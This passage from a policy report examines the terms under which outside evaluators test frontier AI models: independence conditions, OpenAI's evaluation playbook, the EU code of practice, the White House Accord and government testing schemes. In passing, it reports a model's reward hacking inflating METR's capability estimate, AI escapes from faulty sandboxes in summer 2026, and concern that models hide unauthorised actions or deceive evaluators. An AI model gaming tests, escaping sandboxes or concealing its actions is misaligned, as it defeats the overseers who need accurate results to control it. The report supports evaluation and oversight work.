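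4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Evaluators have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and can count on their funding after bad news.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. Sensitive data about customers and other third parties is an exception.

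The agreements of that autumn met these conditions unevenly. METR's access at Anthropic comes close to meeting the fifth condition, but Anthropic's right to redact "any non-public information" is much broader than the third allows. At OpenAI, Apollo Research may talk openly only with pre-approved staff, which does not meet the fifth. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce accepted narrower access at OpenAI than the letter demands. Transluce was open about this, but the letter's minimum conditions have little force if evaluators accept less.

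The letter has gaps too. Under it, a company could probably defend redactions like Anthropic's in November as protecting intellectual property, although the redactions would have to expire. The letter also doesn't specify how long an evaluation lasts or who may halt it.

Even so, the invented evaluator could use the letter to save time, by making it the default for anything the parties have not settled:

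> Where this agreement does not settle a question about independence, access or publication, the parties will follow the AI Evaluator Forum's Minimum Conditions as published on 18 September 2026.

The date matters because the Forum might later revise the text, and neither side should have to accept terms it has not read.

### Agreeing on what counts as a fair test

Developers and evaluators can also argue about method. A developer may dismiss a bad result because some tasks were broken, and an evaluator may suspect that a good result came from a test too weak to find anything. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) could settle some of these arguments beforehand. Under the playbook, the evaluator states which of three claims it is testing: what a model can do at its best, how well safeguards resist attack, or how models compare under equal conditions.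 It then picks a harness (the tools, prompts and control software around the model) that suits the claim.

The harness and the computing budget can greatly change a result. When UK AISI raised the budget in a test of hacking skills from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising. A model can look less capable than it is if the contract gives the evaluator too few tokens. OpenAI wants evaluators to report the score as a lower bound when this happens.

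Evaluators who follow the playbook also check for distortions, such as tasks that nobody could complete or answers that were in the model's training data. These distortions can be large. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete, at a given level of reliability, tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator that receives only the scores cannot make that correction, so the access clause should include the right to read complete transcripts.

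Parts of the playbook amount to promises by OpenAI, which shares advice on how to get the best performance from its models and provides records of their reasoning where evaluators need them to assess deception. An evaluator can cite both promises in a negotiation. But what a report discloses remains "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", so OpenAI keeps its control over publication.

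Governments have produced more basic guidance. Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the US, the UK and the EU, produced *Best Practice* in July 2026. It covers automatically graded tests and assumes that the evaluator uses existing ones. It advises evaluators to decide why they are testing, define exactly what they want to measure, and list what they have left out before they run anything. If an AI model grades the answers, it recommends that people check the model's judgments on a representative sample. This is sound advice for the invented evaluator, which may need AI models to help read its transcripts.

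According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should publish their intent and methods but withhold hazardous data and details of jailbreaks. Those exceptions address misuse and the leaking of test questions into training data. They don't cover a developer's trade secrets, which contracts usually protect as well.

Neither document helps much with the invented engagement's question of whether a model hides unauthorised actions. OpenAI's playbook leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment or a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. The network's document excludes propensities, most problems specific to testing agents, and the interpretation of results. The parties are most likely to disagree in these areas, and they will have to write their own definitions.

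In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to help readers tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one. They run from AAL-1, an audit of a system over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. An assurance level indicates how much confidence a result deserves, while the access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed the same month describe what an evaluator receives. The labels would make it hard for a company to pass off a short AAL-1 audit as permanent supervision. They give evaluators no rights, but a customer or a law could require a particular level.

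### The EU code and the law behind it

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has more force because it is backed by the EU's AI Act. The Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model and reduce that risk, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined.

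The code fixes part of an evaluation's purpose by naming four risks that signatories must always consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Besides running their own tests, signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for these risks.

A signatory may skip the outside tests if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the code's risk assessment, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

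The exception for safer models is easier to abuse than the exception for a failed search, because the developer makes the comparison and may rely on its own tests. For a failed search, the code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate effort. The invented developer plans to release its model in four weeks, which is exactly 20 business days, so it could not let the talks collapse and then claim to have searched early. If the developer had signed the code, the evaluator would have much more bargaining power.

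The code requires "adequate" access to the model, information, time and computing resources. Depending on the risk and the method, this can include the model's internals, its reasoning and a version with few safeguards. "Adequate" can be interpreted broadly, and Charnock and colleagues think that even black-box access with minimal information could satisfy the code. The code is more specific about the quality of evaluations. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, they must show internal validity (the result does not come from a flaw in the test), external validity (it holds under real conditions) and reproducibility (another team could obtain it again).

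The code's most detailed protections for evaluators apply after a model's release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the EU market, to its reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This requirement, too, has an exception for similarly safe or safer models. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data. Technical retaliation would presumably include closing an evaluator's account, so the code covers both protections that Longpre and colleagues wanted from a safe harbour.

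A signatory can delay publication of these evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days (about six weeks), unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. This limit is much shorter than the 90 days common in computer security. An evaluator could reasonably ask for the same limit in a contract for tests before release.

A company that breaks the code commits an offence only if it also breaks the AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Unlike METR at Anthropic or Apollo at OpenAI, these experts do not need the developer's invitation.

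### Yearly audits and the White House Accord

Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual independent audit. Such a duty takes away a developer's strongest bargaining position, the option of having no outside check. It does not guarantee a good audit, since Gujarat's plants had a similar duty and many of their readings were false. Who picks the auditor and what the auditor may see matter at least as much as the duty itself.

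An annual audit is also better suited to a company's practices than to a single model. If auditors visited a developer every January and it released a model in March, customers would use the model for ten months before the next visit. Under DORA, the EU's rules for financial firms, an authority instead validates the scope of each test.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is broader and much weaker. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control over frontier models:

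- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
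- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The external evaluator's task is therefore to check the developer's controls, which is close to what the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation. Such checks are useful after the escapes of summer 2026, because an evaluator might find a faulty sandbox before a model exploits it. But none of the four layers includes a public report, a level of access or a right for the evaluator to continue testing. A company could satisfy the third layer with a private review by a firm it chose. The board committee is the most useful part for an evaluator, who can take a serious finding to it.

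The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. According to the Accord's text, legislation might make sense later. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, said that the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually supply the terms the Accord lacks. But if only developers attend, the standards may reflect what is convenient for them.

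### What government testers get

Government institutes also test models largely by agreement. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US institute, now called CAISI, that provided for access to major new models before and after release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it gave the US institute early access to o3 to test its cyber and biological capabilities. It also said it gave the UK institute early access for tests that included cyber and chemical capabilities.

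OpenAI still describes its work with both institutes as testing partnerships. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the institutes' work on capabilities and on safeguards against biological misuse with concrete improvements to the company's systems. This is evidence of cooperation, but outsiders cannot learn from it how long the institutes get for testing, what they may publish, or what happens if they object to a release.

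The US government's newer testing scheme is no more open. An order Trump signed in June 2026 required a framework by 1 August for voluntary reviews of advanced models, and Semafor reported that officials finished it on time. They then briefed selected companies on it but did not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026).

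The fullest description of the terms is second-hand, from a post on a personal blog. In *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, Goryachev (2026) reports that companies may submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release. In return, the government meets requirements on confidentiality, cyber security and insider risk, and protects the companies' intellectual property. If that is right, the testing period before release has a maximum of 30 days but no stated minimum, so a company could hand over a model two days before launch and still say the government had tested it.

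Secret terms also hurt developers that were not briefed. As Semafor pointed out, they would have to decide whether to join a scheme without seeing its terms. Secrecy also hurts private evaluators, who cannot ask for the access the government gets if they don't know what it is.

Voluntary evaluations can also be harder to refuse when the evaluator is a government. In June, according to Fortune, the US government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then made them available again after working with the company on security. While a developer that turns METR away risks some bad publicity, one that refuses a government with such powers might fear that its launch will be disrupted, even if no contract mentions a penalty.

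### How far the instruments go

The table shows which of the four terms the main instruments settle for a single evaluation. They cover stopping conditions least well. The EU code requires adequate time, but none of them clearly gives an outside evaluator the right to extend its work when it finds something serious.

| Instrument | Purpose | Access | Disclosure | Stopping conditions | What follows a breach |
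|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum's open letter | Independent assessment of risks, practices and incidents | Same as senior risk staff | Public findings, with limited and temporary redactions | Not covered | Public criticism |
| OpenAI's playbook | The evaluator states the claim it is testing | Advice on testing, and reasoning records where needed | A list of what reports should contain, subject to confidentiality | Reports state the budget, but no right to more time | Public criticism |
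| International Network's best practice | The evaluator defines it before testing | Not covered | The evaluator documents its method | Not covered | No penalty |
| AI Assurance Levels | Checking a company's safety and security claims | Deep, secure access to non-public information | A level that readers can compare | From a limited period to continuous work | No penalty, since this is a proposal |
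| EU code of practice | Tests for systemic risks, four of them named | "Adequate" for the risk and method | After release, normally at most 30 business days' delay | "Adequate" time | Possible fines if the company has also broken the AI Act |
| White House Accord | Whether the company's controls work | Not specified | Reports to a board committee | Not specified | No legal penalty |
| US voluntary testing framework | Government review of advanced models | Reportedly up to 30 days before release | Reportedly confidential | Not public | Not public |
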